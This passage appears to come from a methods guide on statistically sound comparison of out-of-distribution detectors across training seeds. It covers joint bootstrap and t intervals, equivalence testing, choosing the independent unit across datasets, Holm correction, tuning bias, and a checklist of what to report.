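If near-copies such as frames from one video are among the test inputs, step 2 should draw whole videos.

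Knopov and Shvai simulated AUROCs that varied by 0.01 between seeds and checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference. Intervals that resampled only test inputs contained it about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because it narrowed the intervals without accounting for the variation between seeds. Intervals from the joint bootstrap contained the true difference 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94–95% with five to eight. When seeds had little effect, these intervals were too wide and contained it 98–100% of the time.

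These figures may be too optimistic for paired detectors, because the differences between them can have very little noise from test inputs. If the differences are normally distributed and that noise is negligible, a bootstrap interval from five seeds contains the true value only about 85% of the time. For the example's five differences, resampling seeds alone gives an interval of 0.036 to 0.048, little more than half as wide as the t interval. With so few seeds, the t interval is better for judging the effect of retraining, and the joint bootstrap is useful for seeing how much noise the test inputs add.

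### When the difference is not significant

An interval that includes zero does not show that two detectors are equally good. To show that they are, researchers must choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 0.01, and check whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.01 and 0.01. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

Knopov and Shvai applied this check to two ways of training a CIFAR-10 model, with two runs of each. The average AUROCs differed by only 0.006, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. If the variation in those runs is typical, two runs per method would have about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference were 0.006. The estimate of 12 is rough because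 it uses a variance calculated from four runs.

Pairing can reduce the number of seeds needed. With five seeds and differences as consistent as those in the worked example, the 90% interval extends 0.008 on either side of the mean, so an average difference within 0.002 of zero would be enough to keep the whole interval within 0.01 of zero.

### Several shifts and datasets

*OOD Detection Methods are Inconsistent across Datasets* (2021) compared softmax confidence, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of normal and shifted datasets. None of the three was consistently best, which more seeds on one dataset could not have shown. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training set, but on only 3 with a tenth of it.

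The seed is the independent unit for a claim about one dataset and one kind of shift, but the dataset is the unit for a claim about datasets in general. Suppose the average lead of neighbour distance is 0.09, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.04 on four datasets, each with ten seeds whose leads have a standard deviation of 0.01. Treating the 40 differences as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.014 to 0.046, which excludes zero. Treating the four dataset averages as the data gives −0.057 to 0.117, which is the right interval for the average lead over datasets in general if the four are typical of the datasets that matter. The lead on a single new dataset is less certain, with a 95% prediction interval of about −0.165 to 0.225.

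Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors by applying a signed-rank test to 54 results, but these came from only six trained networks. Results that share a network, and often the same normal images, are probably correlated, so the test is likely to overstate the evidence. Averaging within each network would leave six values and a smallest possible p-value of 0.031.

Zhou and Lin (2026) handle the problem better in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, a study of how to combine regression models after a shift. They average results over three seeds for each pair of dataset and shift, then compute every main statistic across the 12 pairs. When the right unit is unclear, researchers can try several. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* repeats its comparisons with five resampling units, from single videos to groups of videos that show the same people, and then again with the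 training seeds resampled too.

Each extra comparison increases the chance of a false positive. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that exceeds 0.05. Li and colleagues made two comparisons on 50,000 images with fixed networks, and the smaller p-value was 0.032. Doubling it gives 0.064, so neither difference was significant. An experiment that tests a mean shift, a variance shift and a broader covariate shift separately needs a sign-flip p-value of at most 0.0167 for its strongest result, which requires at least seven seeds.

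Tuning can make one detector look better than the other when it isn't. If ten values of k are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error of 0.01, the best of the ten will look about 0.015 better than it is. The errors are usually correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Researchers should choose k, the feature layer and any temperature on some seeds and shifts, then report results on others. The margin has almost nothing to tune, so they should also keep the tuning effort similar for both detectors.

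Zhou and Lin developed their method on five pairs of dataset and shift and tested it on seven others, after writing down what they expected. Two of the first five expectations were wrong. Without the written record, they could easily have presented those results as predicted.

Szyc and colleagues conclude that a researcher could obtain almost any ranking of detectors by choosing the seed after seeing the results. A published table with one row per seed prevents this if it includes failed runs, and it lets readers recompute the paired interval.

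### What to report

- Which sources of randomness changed between runs, and whether each seed trained a new network
- The rule for stopping training, and the exact version of the network
- Both detectors' results and their difference for every seed, including failed runs
- The mean difference with a paired interval, and whether that interval covers retraining, new test inputs, new reference sets or new datasets
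- The independent unit, and how many there were
- The number of comparisons, and the correction for them
- The seeds and shifts used for tuning, listed separately from those used for the results
- For any claim that two detectors are equally good, the largest difference that would not matter, chosen in advance
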